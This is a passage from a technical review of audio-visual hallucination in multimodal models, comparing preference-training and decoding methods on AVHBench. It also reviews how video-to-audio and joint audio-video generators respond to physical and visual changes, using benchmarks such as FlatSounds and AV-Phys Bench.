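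An attribution pair consists of a preferred and a rejected response to the same input. For example, the model receives the police car with birdsong and the prompt "Describe what you hear." The preferred response is the audio caption of the birdsong clip, and the rejected response is the visual caption of the police car.

A sensitivity pair compares two inputs with the same response. The prompt asks what the model sees and hears, and the response is the full original caption, which mentions both the car and the siren. The model should give this caption a higher probability with the original soundtrack than with birdsong.

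Each kind of pair has a weakness that the other partly offsets. The rejected response in an attribution pair is a true statement about the picture, not an invented sound, so a model can improve just by learning to answer questions about sound with words about sound. The sensitivity pair makes the model less likely to mention a siren when the audio is birdsong, but it penalises the whole caption, including the correct mention of the police car still on screen.

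The team trained VideoLLaMA2, a 7-billion-parameter model, for about three hours on one graphics processor. They updated only the audio projection layer, which connects the audio encoder to the language model. This training therefore cannot change the model's answers about silent video, but it can change answers about the picture when there is a soundtrack, because the language model receives both streams together.

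The next table gives results on AVHBench's questions about sound and on CMM's visual-dominance category, which uses real clips with silent objects in view. Half of AVHBench's answers are "yes", so the published precision and recall are enough to calculate how often each model reported a sound that was absent and how often it missed one that was present. The DPO row gives results for training on unaltered clips to prefer audio-visual responses over purely visual ones.

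| Training | AVHBench accuracy | Absent sounds reported | Present sounds missed | CMM, correct "no" | CMM, correct "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 40.5% | 11.5% | 64.5% | 82.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on captions | 76.2% | 31.2% | 16.5% | 71.5% | 80.5% |
| DPO | 76.0% | 37.0% | 11.1% | 72.0% | 82.5% |
| OmniDPO | 78.4% | 24.9% | 18.4% | 77.5% | 77.0% |
| ACPO | 79.9% | 23.1% | 17.2% | 82.0% | 80.5% |

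ACPO nearly halved the rate of invented sounds, but the model also missed more real ones. Baid and colleagues reimplemented OmniDPO, which gained 4.4 points on AVHBench, compared with 5.9 for ACPO. ACPO draws 60% of each training batch from the swapped-audio pairs and the rest from OmniDPO's types of pair. The comparison with OmniDPO therefore gives the best estimate of what the swaps contributed, which is 1.5 points on AVHBench and rather more on CMM.

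Removing either kind of pair made little difference. Accuracy was 79.1% without attribution pairs and 79.3% without sensitivity pairs, or about 18 and 14 fewer correct answers out of 2,290 than with both. Training on attribution pairs alone gave 77.7% when the new soundtrack was very unlike the original scene, 77.0% when it was similar, and 76.9% with no swap. Baid and colleagues call the swaps essential to these pairs, but training without them produced most of the improvement over the untrained model's 74.0%.

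Training on sensitivity pairs alone reached 79.8%, almost as high as the full mixture, and worked slightly better with similar soundtracks than with dissimilar ones. But it lowered accuracy on AVHBench's questions about the picture to below the untrained model's level. Baid and colleagues attribute this to too much reliance on sound. The penalty on true words about the picture may also have contributed. With the full mixture, accuracy on those questions rose slightly, from 77.2% before training to 77.7%.

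### Describing the sound and describing the picture

Yes-or-no questions cannot show whether a model describes sounds better, so the team also tested captions. They took 400 clips with distinct sounds and made 400 versions with plausible soundtracks from elsewhere. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote separate reference captions for sound and picture, and the team checked a tenth of them. The scores below use CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches the reference.

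| Training | Sound: matched | Sound: swapped | Picture: matched | Picture: swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 13.1 | 28.5 | 29.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.3 | 16.9 | 33.6 | 40.4 |
| DPO | 27.6 | 16.5 | 23.3 | 27.1 |
| OmniDPO | 33.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| ACPO | 43.6 | 30.6 | 27.6 | 29.7 |

The ACPO version describes sound far better than the others. Given a video of frogs with a soundtrack of a woman speaking and a cat meowing, it described the woman and the cat, while every other version reported croaking.

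Most of the improvement, however, also appears on matched clips. The drop from matched to swapped soundtracks was 14.8 points before training and 13.0 after ACPO. On METEOR, a second measure of wording, the drop was 3.8 before and 3.7 after. ACPO's model describes sound much better in general, but a misleading picture lowers its scores nearly as much as before. The general gain may come partly from practice at writing this kind of caption, since ACPO trains on short captions about sound alone, much like the references, while supervised fine-tuning used the joint captions.

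METEOR scores for captions of the picture fell slightly, from 22.7 to 20.4 on matched clips and from 23.2 to 20.2 on swapped ones. When a sound suggested an object that was not visible, the share of correct "no" answers on CMM fell from 84.5% to 82.0%. Baid and colleagues point out that the untrained model resisted misleading sounds partly by ignoring sound altogether, so some loss is to be expected once a model uses the audio. Brief sounds remain difficult, and no version detected a coin clinking under speech.

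### MoD-DPO's terms for invariance and sensitivity

Chaubey and colleagues based modality-decoupled DPO (MoD-DPO), mentioned earlier, on invariance and sensitivity. They extend the usual objective behind DPO with a penalty if the output changes when they corrupt the irrelevant stream, and a reward if it changes when they corrupt the relevant one.

Let *m*(*a*, *v*) be the margin log *p*(*y*⁺ | *a*, *v*) − log *p*(*y*⁻ | *a*, *v*), let *m*₀ be the same margin for the frozen original model, and let primes mark corrupted inputs. For a question about sound, the resulting loss is −log σ(*z*), with

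*z* = τ *m*(*a*, *v*) − β *m*₀(*a*, *v*) − β_inv *m*(*a*, *v*′) + β_sens *m*(*a*′, *v*)

and τ = β + β_inv − β_sens. Chaubey and colleagues set β to 0.1, β_inv to 0.02 and β_sens to 0.05, so τ is 0.07.

The corrupted inputs affect the model less directly here than in ACPO, where sensitivity pairs directly lower a response's probability on the swapped input. Training treats the margins on corrupted inputs as constants, so each step changes the model only through *m*(*a*, *v*), the margin on the uncorrupted clip. The corrupted margins affect only each example's weight in the update, which is proportional to σ(−*z*).

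Suppose a trumpet is playing, the preferred answer is "trumpet" and the rejected answer is "cello". The margins below are invented. Training has just begun, so *m* and *m*₀ are equal.

| Picture | *m*(*a*, *v*) | Picture corrupted, *m*(*a*, *v*′) | Sound corrupted, *m*(*a*′, *v*) | *z* | Weight σ(−*z*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cello | 0 | 3 | −4 | −0.26 | 0.56 |
| Trumpet | 6 | 3 | 4 | −0.04 | 0.51 |

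Ordinary DPO would give both examples a weight of 0.50. MoD-DPO gives more weight to the clip whose picture points to the wrong answer, and less to the one the model could answer without the audio. The difference is small with these numbers, but the training responses are full sentences, whose margins can be much larger.

An extended version, MoD-DPO++, adds a term that penalizes answers the model would give from the question's text alone. The term uses the probabilities that the original model assigns to the two responses when it is given no audio or video. The loss as printed adds this term at the end, where it would have no effect on training because the original model is frozen. The reward formula implies that the term belongs inside σ with the others.

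### Training data and results for MoD-DPO

The training set has 18,112 preference examples from 10,854 videos. Separate programs described the sound and the picture, so neither description could include details from the other stream. In most cases Chaubey and colleagues then combined audio and video from different files. The rejected responses contain details from the wrong stream. For a clip with a panting dog and a silent chair, the rejected answer to a question about the chair is that a dog "can be seen barking on the noisy chair".

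Chaubey and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni on this data with each method and tested it on AVHBench. They use "precision" for accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" and "recall" for accuracy on the others, so the table gives the corresponding error rates instead.

| Training | Questions about sound | Absent sounds reported | Present sounds missed | Questions about picture | Do sound and picture match? |
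|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 40.2% | 5.1% | 84.2% | 54.7% |
| DPO | 79.7% | 34.2% | 6.5% | 84.4% | 59.3% |
| OmniDPO | 80.8% | 24.8% | 13.6% | 85.3% | 61.5% |
| MoD-DPO | 82.5% | 28.7% | 6.4% | 87.7% | 69.1% |
| MoD-DPO++ | 83.4% | 27.0% | 6.2% | 88.2% | 69.7% |

OmniDPO reported slightly fewer nonexistent sounds than MoD-DPO++ but missed more than twice as many real ones. MoD-DPO++ has the higher accuracy because training reduced its reports of nonexistent sounds with almost no increase in missed sounds. In the last column, the untrained model accepted only 9.8% of genuine matches and MoD-DPO++ accepted 43.3%, so the improvement came from fewer false reports of a mismatch. MoD-DPO++ detected 96.0% of real mismatches, down from 99.6% before training.

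MiniCPM-o 2.6 improved by a similar amount, from 74.5% to 79.5% on questions about sound. On CMM's visual-dominance category, Qwen2.5-Omni's correct "no" answers rose from 67.7% to 75.1% and its correct "yes" answers from 87.8% to 91.3%.

The questions in the training data use the same wording as AVHBench's, such as "Is the chair making sound in the audio?", so some of the improvement over the untrained model may come from training on that wording. That would not explain MoD-DPO's lead over DPO and OmniDPO, which used the same data. Those two also trained for four epochs (passes through the data), while MoD-DPO trained for one.

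Averaged over the three AVHBench tasks, accuracy was 72.1% before training, 79.7% with MoD-DPO and 80.4% with MoD-DPO++. Versions with only some of the extra terms scored between 73.9% and 77.0%. The choice of corrupted input mattered about as much:

| Corrupted input for MoD-DPO++ | AVHBench average |
|---|---|
| All zeros | 77.0% |
| Random noise | 79.9% |
| Audio or video from another clip | 79.0% |
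| Gradually added noise, 10 steps | 72.7% |
| Gradually added noise, 50 steps | 76.9% |
| Gradually added noise, 500 steps | 80.4% |

Ten steps of noise leave the input almost unchanged, so the sensitivity term pushes the model to change its output when the input has barely changed. Heavy noise worked slightly better than swapping in another clip. This need not contradict Baid and colleagues' objection, because most of MoD-DPO's uncorrupted clips already combine sound and picture from different files, and the rejected responses describe what the wrong stream contains. The conflict is therefore in the data before any corruption, and the corrupted copy only has to remove the evidence. Replacing those rejected responses with irrelevant ones lowered the average from 80.4% to 77.9%.

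Chaubey and colleagues also derived a version for questions that need both streams. It drops the invariance term, since neither stream is irrelevant. Adding this version to training did not significantly reduce hallucination. Their project page reports consistent improvements on three general benchmarks of audio and video understanding, so the training does not appear to have damaged other abilities.

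### Thud's training for synchronisation

Preference pairs can also teach a model about timing. Wen and colleagues trained the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Omni on shifted clips, first with supervised fine-tuning on examples from their altered videos, then with DPO on 10,000 examples that mixed questions about timing with ordinary questions about video.

The timing pairs use the same two responses for a clip and its shifted copy. The response describing a synchronised soundtrack is preferred for the original, and the one describing a shift is preferred for the copy. A model that always answers "synchronised" is right about the original but wrong about the copy, so the default answer that hid its failure on unaltered clips no longer works.

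For the general part of the mixture, Gemini generated questions that need the audio, and people filtered them. The team kept only those that GPT failed to answer without the sound, which removes many questions a model could answer by guessing. The table compares accuracy on the team's own synchronisation test, two general video benchmarks, and VGGSoundSync, which the team did not train on.

| Training | Own synchronisation test | VGGSoundSync | Video-MME | LVBench |
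|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 36.8% | 69.2% | 49.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on timing and general data | 76.1% | 46.7% | 43.8% | 40.8% |
| DPO with the model's own errors as rejected responses | 75.4% | 55.7% | 69.3% | 50.9% |
| DPO with the final mixture | 83.1% | 56.4% | 70.1% | 52.1% |

The starting score of 34.3% is barely above the 33.3% that a model would get by always answering "synchronised", since one clip in three is unaltered. The improvement on VGGSoundSync is smaller but more important, because it shows that the model did not just learn the format of Wen and colleagues' test. However, most of that improvement did not depend on the timing pairs. DPO with the model's own errors as rejected responses reached 55.7%, less than a point below the final mixture.

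Supervised fine-tuning on the mixed data lowered the model's Video-MME score by 25 points. Wen and colleagues conclude that preference training is the key to improving timing without such a loss. However, their supervised and DPO runs differed in more than the training method. The supervised runs updated the whole model for three epochs, while DPO used LoRA for one epoch. DPO also started from a different supervised checkpoint, trained only on synchronisation data. That checkpoint already scored 73.9% on the synchronisation test, but they report no Video-MME score for it, so it is unclear whether DPO reversed a loss from the first stage or there was little loss to reverse.

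Training on timing barely helped the model with muted and swapped soundtracks. After the team added a small number of muted and swapped examples through supervised fine-tuning, the model ranked first on swapped clips and second on muted ones among those compared. Across all three kinds of change, it scored an average of 28 points higher than the original Qwen3-Omni. The team has not yet run a full training study on these examples, so it remains unclear how well preference pairs would work for silence and swaps.

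### Correcting answers without training

Contrastive decoding leaves the model as it is and corrects its probabilities while it answers. In the simplest form, the model processes the input twice, once intact and once with a stream masked, and each possible next word *y* gets the score

(1 + α) log *p*(*y* | *a*, *v*) − α log *p*(*y* | *a*′, *v*)

The second term subtracts the model's prediction without the sound. Suppose a video shows a silent police car and the model is asked whether it hears a siren. Its margin for "yes" is 0.5 with the soundtrack and 2 with the sound masked. With α = 1, the corrected margin is 2 × 0.5 − 2 = −1, so the answer changes to "no". If a siren is audible and the margin with sound is 4, the corrected margin is 2 × 4 − 2 = 6 and the answer stays "yes".

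Contrastive decoding needs no training data, but it requires extra computation for every answer and cannot recover a sound that the audio encoder failed to capture. In tests by Chaubey and colleagues, AVCD, an audio-visual version by Jung, Jang and Chung, raised Qwen2.5-Omni's AVHBench average from 72.1% to 75.6%, less than half of MoD-DPO++'s gain.

### Comparing gains on AVHBench

Ma and Lin collected published results for methods applied to Qwen2.5-Omni and tested on AVHBench's questions about sound. MAD, another decoding method, adapts the weight of each stream. The audio-swap row gives results from Chen, Chakka and colleagues' training on AudioSet clips, described in the previous section. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

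| Method | Starting accuracy | Gain in points | Final accuracy | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVCD | 73.0% | 2.8 | 75.8% | 10% |
| MAD | 73.0% | 5.7 | 78.7% | 21% |
| ACPO | 66.7% | 2.6 | 69.3% | 8% |
| OmniDPO | 67.6% | 9.9 | 77.5% | 31% |
| MoD-DPO++ | 77.4% | 6.0 | 83.4% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on audio swaps | 71.7% | 8.2 | 79.9% | 29% |
| DMC-Repair | 61.9% | 5.8 | 67.7% | 15% |
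| DMC-Repair, then reinforcement learning | 61.9% | 11.3 | 73.2% | 30% |

DMC-Repair followed by reinforcement learning has the largest gain, but its final accuracy is below MoD-DPO++'s starting score. The starting scores differ by up to 15.5 points, which is more than any method gained. Ma and Lin's starting score is low partly because they began with their own fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Omni. The other teams also report different scores for the original model, presumably because they used different prompts or video settings, or interpreted the answers differently. Qwen2.5-Omni falsely detected about 64% of absent sounds in the results that Baid and colleagues quote for comparison, while Chaubey and colleagues measured 40%.

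A method's gain can depend heavily on the test setup. OmniDPO raised accuracy by 9.9 points in its developers' results, 4.4 in Baid and colleagues' reimplementation on VideoLLaMA2, and 3.4 in Chaubey and colleagues' comparison. ACPO's gain was 2.6 points in the table but 5.9 on VideoLLaMA2. Comparisons within one team's experiments are therefore more reliable than the ranking in this table.

Equal gains in accuracy can reflect opposite changes. ACPO on VideoLLaMA2, MoD-DPO++, and DMC-Repair before reinforcement learning each improved accuracy by almost 6 points. Ma and Lin report accuracy on audible objects separately, so readers can calculate the error rate on absent sounds from that figure and the overall score.

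| Method | Absent sounds: errors before and after | Present sounds: errors before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ACPO | 40.5% → 23.1% | 11.5% → 17.2% |
| MoD-DPO++ | 40.2% → 27.0% | 5.1% → 6.2% |
| DMC-Repair | 25.3% → 26.3% | 50.9% → 38.3% |
| DMC-Repair, then reinforcement learning | 25.3% → 29.0% | 50.9% → 24.6% |

ACPO and MoD-DPO++ started with models that answered "yes" too often, and mainly reduced reports of sounds that weren't there. Ma and Lin's starting model missed half of the sounds present, and its AVHBench gain came from detecting more of them. It made slightly more errors on absent sounds after the repair, and more again after reinforcement learning. Their tests on conflict cases still show that the image influenced the model's answers less, but the AVHBench gain is not evidence that DMC-Repair reduces video-driven audio hallucination.

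## Generating sound from video: which visual changes should alter the sound

Only some properties of the picture are irrelevant to the sound, so a video-to-audio generator cannot learn to ignore the whole picture, as a model that answers questions about a soundtrack can. When the frames show a spoon hitting a jar, the spoon, the metal it is made of and the moment of impact should affect the sound, but the colour of the wall behind the spoon should not.

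Developers therefore have to decide, for each kind of visual change, whether the sound should respond and how.

### Sorting the changes

In many of these cases, acoustics determines whether a visual change should alter the sound. The table combines examples from *Benchmarking Single-Factor Physical Video-to-Audio Generation* (Li, Gururani and colleagues, 2026) with some simple cases for comparison.

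| Change in the picture | Should the sound change? |
|---|---|
| Metal replaces foam in an impact | Yes, it should reach its peak faster |
| The impact is on glass instead of wood | Yes, it should be brighter, with more energy at high frequencies |
| A metal sheet hangs freely instead of lying on a table | Yes, it should ring for longer |
| Someone shakes a jar of coins instead of a jar of sand | Yes, its loudness should fluctuate more |
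| Someone claps in a stairwell instead of a furnished room | Yes, it should reverberate more |
| The impact comes half a second later | Yes, but only in its timing |
| Someone repaints the cup | Hardly at all |
| An editor converts the video to grey | No, unless the colour helped to identify the material |

Fullness is harder because its effect on pitch depends on what is vibrating. *Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 41 physical principles linking picture and sound, two of which concern containers of water. Adding water to a wine glass increases the vibrating mass, and pitch is proportional to 1/√mass, so the glass rings lower. Adding water to a bottle leaves less air to vibrate when someone blows across the top, and pitch is proportional to 1/√volume, so halving the air raises the pitch by a factor of about 1.4. A generator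 that has learned to lower the pitch whenever a container is fuller will get the bottle wrong.

There is also no fixed rule for whether a change in colour should alter the sound, because colour can show what an object is made of or what state it is in. Rust is orange, and wet leaves are usually darker than dry ones, which make more high-frequency sound underfoot. When Li and colleagues had a program write visual captions, they told it to identify materials from cues such as reflections, translucency, grain and corrosion. Converting a video to greyscale removes part of that evidence.

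Enforcing invariance to colour can make sound predictions less accurate, as an invented example shows. Suppose the footage is so blurred that only a cup's colour is clear. Silver and red cups are equally common, and 90% of the silver cups and 20% of the red cups are metal. The sound of a metal cup has the value 1, and the sound of a plastic cup has the value 0. A predictor that uses colour does best by outputting 0.9 for silver and 0.2 for red, with an average squared error of 0.125. A predictor that must ignore colour does best by outputting 0.55 for both, with an error of 0.2475, almost twice as large.

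The earlier result that the best predictor ignores the nuisance does not apply here, because it assumes that the video reveals everything else that determines the sound. In sharp footage, where reflections and grain identify the material, ignoring the colour would reduce accuracy only slightly. If someone paints the metal cups red, the predictor that uses colour will fail.

### Editing MMAudio's input

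Xu and colleagues edited real videos to test how much the sound generator MMAudio responds to visual changes that should not affect the sound. They used 24 clips, some from a collection of human actions and some from MMAudio's own examples, and generated sound for each with three random seeds. They used the same starting noise for the original and edited versions of a clip, so any difference in the sound came from the edit.

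They compared the sounds using CLAP, a model that places sounds and written descriptions in a common space. They measured the distance between the two sounds in that space and how often the closest class of sound changed, for example from hammering to footsteps.

| Edit | Runs in which the sound class changed | 95% interval | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% brighter | 22% | 13–32% | 0.060 |
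| Played backwards | 44% | 33–57% | 0.276 |
| Colours rotated | 54% | 43–65% | 0.357 |
| Noise of the same size as the colour rotation | 65% | 54–76% | 0.472 |
| Converted to grey | 62% | 51–74% | 0.342 |
| Noise of the same size as the grey conversion | 60% | 49–71% | 0.400 |

For comparison, the average distance between sounds for two different videos was 0.673. Converting a video to grey therefore changed the sound about half as much as replacing the video did.

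These are large departures from invariance. Neither colour edit changes the motion, yet each changed the class of sound in more than half of the runs. Even the 2% increase in brightness, which a viewer would hardly notice, changed it in 22%. Some of those changes may be trivial, since a small shift can switch the label when two classes are nearly tied. But near-ties can't be the whole explanation, because the distances were much larger for the colour edits.

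The noise controls are the reason not to call this a colour shortcut. Xu and colleagues adjusted random pixel noise until it altered each video as much as the colour edit did. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the typical change was about 0.10 for grey conversion and 0.17 for colour rotation. Noise isn't associated with any particular event, but it changed the sound class about as often as grey conversion and somewhat more often than colour rotation. If MMAudio were mainly using colour to identify events, colour edits should have changed the sound class more often than noise of the same size.

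If a model relies on colour as a shortcut, the wrong sound it produces should also be one that usually goes with the new colour. In the Colored-MNIST experiment described earlier, the model played the tone of the digit that normally had the colour on screen. Xu and colleagues' test of MMAudio measures only whether the class changed, not whether the new class usually goes with the new colours. Checking this would require knowing which colours and events occur together in MMAudio's training data.

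The controls don't rule out a colour shortcut in MMAudio either. Noise can hide the edges and movements that show what is happening, whereas rotating the colours mostly leaves them visible. Two edits that alter pixels by the same amount can therefore disrupt the model for different reasons, and a colour shortcut could exist alongside the model's general brittleness without showing up in the controls.

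### Less response to everything

Xu and colleagues then tried to make MMAudio less sensitive to colour by fine-tuning it with a version of their consistency penalty. Let *u*(*x*, *t*, *v*) be the direction in which MMAudio moves a partly formed sound *x* at step *t*, given video *v*, and let *u*₀ be the same quantity for a frozen copy of the original model. With *v*′ as a recoloured copy of the video, the penalty is

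E‖*u*(*x*, *t*, *v*′) − *u*₀(*x*, *t*, *v*)‖²

The first loss term trains the model to respond to the recoloured video as the original model responded to the unaltered one. A second term keeps the model's response to unaltered videos close to the original model's. Neither term uses recorded sound, so the training cannot correct the original model's mistakes.

The researchers fine-tuned the model for 1,500 steps on 18 videos and repeated this three times. They tested each version on another 12 videos with two seeds.

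| Edit | Sound class changed, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to grey | 70.8% | 54.2% |
| Colours rotated | 62.5% | 63.9% |
| Noise | 83.3% | 70.8% |
| Played backwards | 58.3% | 43.1% |

After fine-tuning, the model's response to grey conversion fell by almost a quarter. But its response to reversal, which changes the motion, fell by slightly more than a quarter, and its response to noise also fell. Its response to colour rotation, which the training should have reduced, did not fall. Xu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had made the model less responsive to changes in its input generally.

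The penalty allows this outcome because the model can reduce it by responding less to fine visual detail of any kind. Each training pair shows the same motion in different colours and should produce the same sound. No pair shows two slightly different motions that should produce different sounds. The second term preserved large differences, since the average distance between sounds for different videos barely changed, from 0.67 to 0.69. But telling a piano from a passing train takes much less sensitivity than telling a light tap from a heavy one.

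The evidence for lost sensitivity is weaker than the percentages suggest. Twelve videos with two seeds make 24 runs, so the drop for grey conversion is four runs and the drop for reversal is between three and four. Sound class is also a poor measure of whether a model responds properly to reversal. A reversed clip of hammering still shows hammering, so only the timing of the blows should change, not the class. For such clips, fewer class changes would be an improvement.

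Anyone who trains a generator to ignore a visual property therefore needs a second test that makes visual changes which should alter the sound and measures whether the sound changes correctly. Two benchmarks mostly test whether generators respond to visual factors that should affect the sound, though Xu and colleagues cite them as evidence that generators respond to factors they should ignore.

### Pairs that differ in one physical factor

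Li and colleagues built one of these benchmarks, FlatSounds, by filming everyday objects indoors with smartphones. The 185 clips show actions such as tapping, clapping and plucking, with the time of each sound marked and checked by hand. The team combined them into 178 pairs whose clips differ in one physical factor, such as the material of an object or the fullness of a jar. Another 90 tests each use a single clip, for example to check that the pitch rises as someone plays ascending notes on a piano.

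Two recordings of the same action never have quite the same timing, so the team slowed down or sped up the video between impacts in one clip until its impacts coincided with those in the other. Any difference between the generated sounds therefore cannot come from the timing of the impacts.

For each pair, someone with knowledge of acoustics specified which property of the sound should change and in which direction. There are nine properties:

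- Three describe how loudness develops: how fast a sound reaches its peak, how fast it decays and how much it fluctuates.
- Four describe its frequencies: pitch, brightness, how far the energy extends into high frequencies and how quickly the spectrum changes.
- Two describe the room: how long reverberation lasts and how strong the direct sound is relative to it.

A generator passes if the pitch changes in the right direction between the empty jar and the full one, by more than a minimum amount, even if neither pitch is exactly right. Li and colleagues generate ten sounds for each video and report a confidence score, which is the weighted share of attempts that pass. Half of each attempt's weight depends on whether the sounds occur at the right times and half on whether they are the right kind of sound, so a badly timed crash counts for less even if its pitch changes correctly.

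The team tested five generators with and without a written caption of the scene. MMAudio-Phys is their version of MMAudio, which they trained further with captions that describe materials and physical causes. "Impacts matched" is the share of marked impacts that have a generated sound close enough in time. "Right kind of sound" is a CLAP score.

| Model | Confidence: no caption | Caption | Impacts matched: no caption | Caption | Right kind of sound: no caption | Caption |
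|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-V2A | 0.296 | 0.305 | 91.5% | 90.2% | 0.593 | 0.633 |
| MMAudio-Phys | 0.289 | 0.306 | 83.7% | 82.7% | 0.602 | 0.630 |
| MMAudio | 0.221 | 0.226 | 75.8% | 75.0% | 0.616 | 0.642 |
| ThinkSound | 0.219 | 0.228 | 75.1% | 74.8% | 0.548 | 0.573 |
| FoleyCrafter | 0.217 | 0.205 | 83.4% | 66.5% | 0.548 | 0.573 |

All of the confidence scores are low. A generator that changed its sounds in a random direction would pass nearly half of the tests that require only an increase or a decrease, as long as the changes were large enough to count. An attempt fails if the change goes the wrong way, but also if it is too small or if the program cannot find the impacts, and the weights lower the score for poor timing or the wrong kind of sound. Li and colleagues report the original recordings' timing scores but not their confidence scores, so it is unclear how close to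 1 a perfect generator could get.

Averaged over the ten rows of results, models did best on how quickly the spectrum changes (0.289) and on brightness (0.284), and worst on the balance between direct and reverberant sound (0.198). Part of the difficulty is that a room's acoustics are hard to show unambiguously on screen, which is also why the team included fewer tests of rooms.

A pass also doesn't show which visual feature the model used. A metal spoon and a wooden one differ in colour as well as material, so a model could pass by associating brown with duller sounds. Adding a pair of spoons that differ only in paint would test for this, since a model that relied on colour would change the sound for that pair too.

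### Captions help with what, video with when

Li and colleagues' main finding is that, with captions, the models more often generate the right kind of sound and respond better to physical changes, but synchronise the sound less well with the video. They interpret this to mean that the models use the text to determine what to generate and the video to determine when, and that the text interferes with the timing.

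Captions raised confidence for every model except FoleyCrafter and lowered the share of matched impacts for all five. On VGGSound, a larger collection of online videos, all five also synchronised slightly better without captions, according to a program that estimates the offset between sound and picture.

The effect is small, though, except for FoleyCrafter, which lost 17 percentage points of matched impacts. No other model in the table lost more than 1.3 points. The largest gain in confidence was 0.017, and some of that may come from the weights, since captions also improved the kind of sound generated. In a separate timing test on all 185 clips, Hunyuan-V2A matched 65.2% of impacts with captions and 68.6% without them, still far below the 97.1% for the original recordings.

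Physical accuracy scores are almost equally low with and without captions, which suggests that the generators get little reliable physical information from either the text or the video. This reading fits the scores better than that of Li and colleagues, who describe the drop without captions as pronounced and take it as a sign that models read the physics from text.

The results for MMAudio-Phys further complicate their interpretation. Without captions it still scored 0.289, compared with 0.221 for MMAudio, so its advantage doesn't come only from reading physical details in the caption. Training with detailed descriptions may have taught it to extract more from the video. The gain could also come from its additional 700,000 training steps on about 3,360 hours of material, which included objects being struck and liquids being poured.

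The measure of matched impacts is also flawed, because it doesn't penalise extra sounds, so a generator that clattered continually could match most impacts by chance. Li and colleagues chose not to penalise extra sounds because a real room may contain noises that nobody marked.

### Do listeners agree?

To check their measures, Li and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of soundtracks for the same video. They collected 578 valid comparisons from 382 workers, covering 40 videos and the five models with captions. The workers considered synchronisation, sounds that did not belong and physical plausibility together. Li and colleagues then converted the workers' choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players.

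| Model | Elo rating | Rank by confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-V2A | 1556 | 2 |
| MMAudio-Phys | 1550 | 1 |
| ThinkSound | 1509 | 3 |
| MMAudio | 1447 | 4 |
| FoleyCrafter | 1438 | 5 |

The two rankings differ only in the order of the top two models. Their ratings are so close that Hunyuan-V2A should win about 51% of direct comparisons. The rank correlation is 0.9, compared with 0.7 for the best of the standard measures and 0.2 for CLAP.

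With only five models, these correlations are fragile. Five of the 120 possible orderings of the models agree with the listeners' ranking at least this well, so a random ordering would do so about 4% of the time. The share of matched impacts also had a correlation of 0.9, so listeners may have preferred the same models for their timing. The study therefore cannot show that they cared about the physical changes.

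### When a model generates the picture too

Some models generate video and sound together from a written description. They have to meet the same physical constraints as models that add sound to existing video, but they can also change the picture. Cui and colleagues tested seven of these models with AV-Phys Bench, the second benchmark that Xu and colleagues cite. It has 268 prompts that describe ordinary physical events and 53 that describe impossible ones.

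In some of the ordinary prompts, such as a coin spinning on a table, nothing about the source or its surroundings changes. In others, an action changes the sound, such as turning up a volume knob, or the surroundings change, as when someone shuts a ringing alarm clock in a foam-lined box. Three people judged each clip against a list of yes-or-no statements written for its prompt. A clip passes on physics only if the majority answers yes to every statement about the physics of the picture, the sound and the relation between them.

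| Model | Nothing changes | An action changes the sound | The surroundings change | All ordinary prompts | Impossible prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 73.2% | 55.2% | 72.2% | 66.0% | 20.8% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 43.3% | 26.7% | 25.0% | 34.3% | 18.9% |
| Veo 3.1 (fast version) | 31.5% | 12.4% | 13.9% | 21.6% | 11.3% |

The four open models did much worse. LTX-2.3 passed 9.7% of the ordinary prompts, and JavisDiT++, a successor to the generator trained with edited negatives, passed none.

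Generating the right objects and sounds is evidently easier than getting their physics right. Seedance included everything the prompt described in 90.3% of its clips, and Veo in 79.5%. Veo showed a large dog and a small dog barking in sync with the sound, but gave both a large dog's deep bark. JavisDiT++ showed someone knocking gently and then hard, with almost the same sound each time. Seedance showed someone striking xylophone bars from longest to shortest, but the melody went up and down when the pitch should have risen with each bar. These are failures of sensitivity, because the picture changed in a way that matters and the sound did not change to match.

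Cui and colleagues conclude that changing scenes are harder than steady ones. This holds for all three models in the table when an action changes the sound. But when the surroundings changed, Seedance did almost as well as in steady scenes. Only 36 prompts test changes in the surroundings, so small differences between models on them are unreliable. The all-or-nothing rule also lowers the scores. On average, Seedance's clips satisfied 83.9% of the physical statements, and Veo's satisfied 55.3%.

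Most prompts state the expected result, such as the ringing becoming quieter and muffled, so a model could pass by following the text without having learned how a foam-lined box changes sound. To test this, the team removed the result from 195 prompts and generated new clips with Seedance. The pass rate was 59.5%, compared with 62.6% for the original prompts, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.49). Seedance, at least, does not seem to need the prompt to describe how the sound should change.

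Human judges are expensive, so the team also built an automatic judge from Gemini and tools that measure properties such as pitch, loudness and reverberation. Its pass-or-fail decisions matched the human majority 78.7% of the time, and its scores across models and criteria correlated strongly with the human scores (0.934). But it passed only 20.1% of Seedance's clips on physics, less than a third of the share that human judges passed, and gave Kling the same score. It could therefore mislead developers who use it to train or compare the best models.

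The impossible prompts describe a kind of mismatched pair, such as a cat that opens its mouth and barks, or a ball that splashes on a dry gym floor. A clip passes if it contains the requested violation. For the gym prompt, Seedance covered the floor with a thin layer of water, which made the splash plausible. For a prompt in which a voice becomes clearer when a helmet's visor closes, it produced a muffled voice.

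Cui and colleagues attribute Seedance's failures to strong physical expectations that the model cannot override when prompted. But learned associations between sound and picture would cause the same failures, since voices in recordings are also muffled when a visor closes. Prompts for impossible scenes cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the usual sound is also the physically correct one. A possible but unusual scene could, such as a police car driving past with its lights on and its siren off.

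## When one stream is legitimate evidence about the other

Generators have to use the picture, but a model that answers questions about sound can also have good reason to. If traffic nearly drowns out a cello, someone who can see the cello will identify it more often than someone who can't. This leads to an objection to training for invariance, which has four premises:

1. In ordinary recordings, the picture contains information about the sound that a noisy or ambiguous soundtrack does not.
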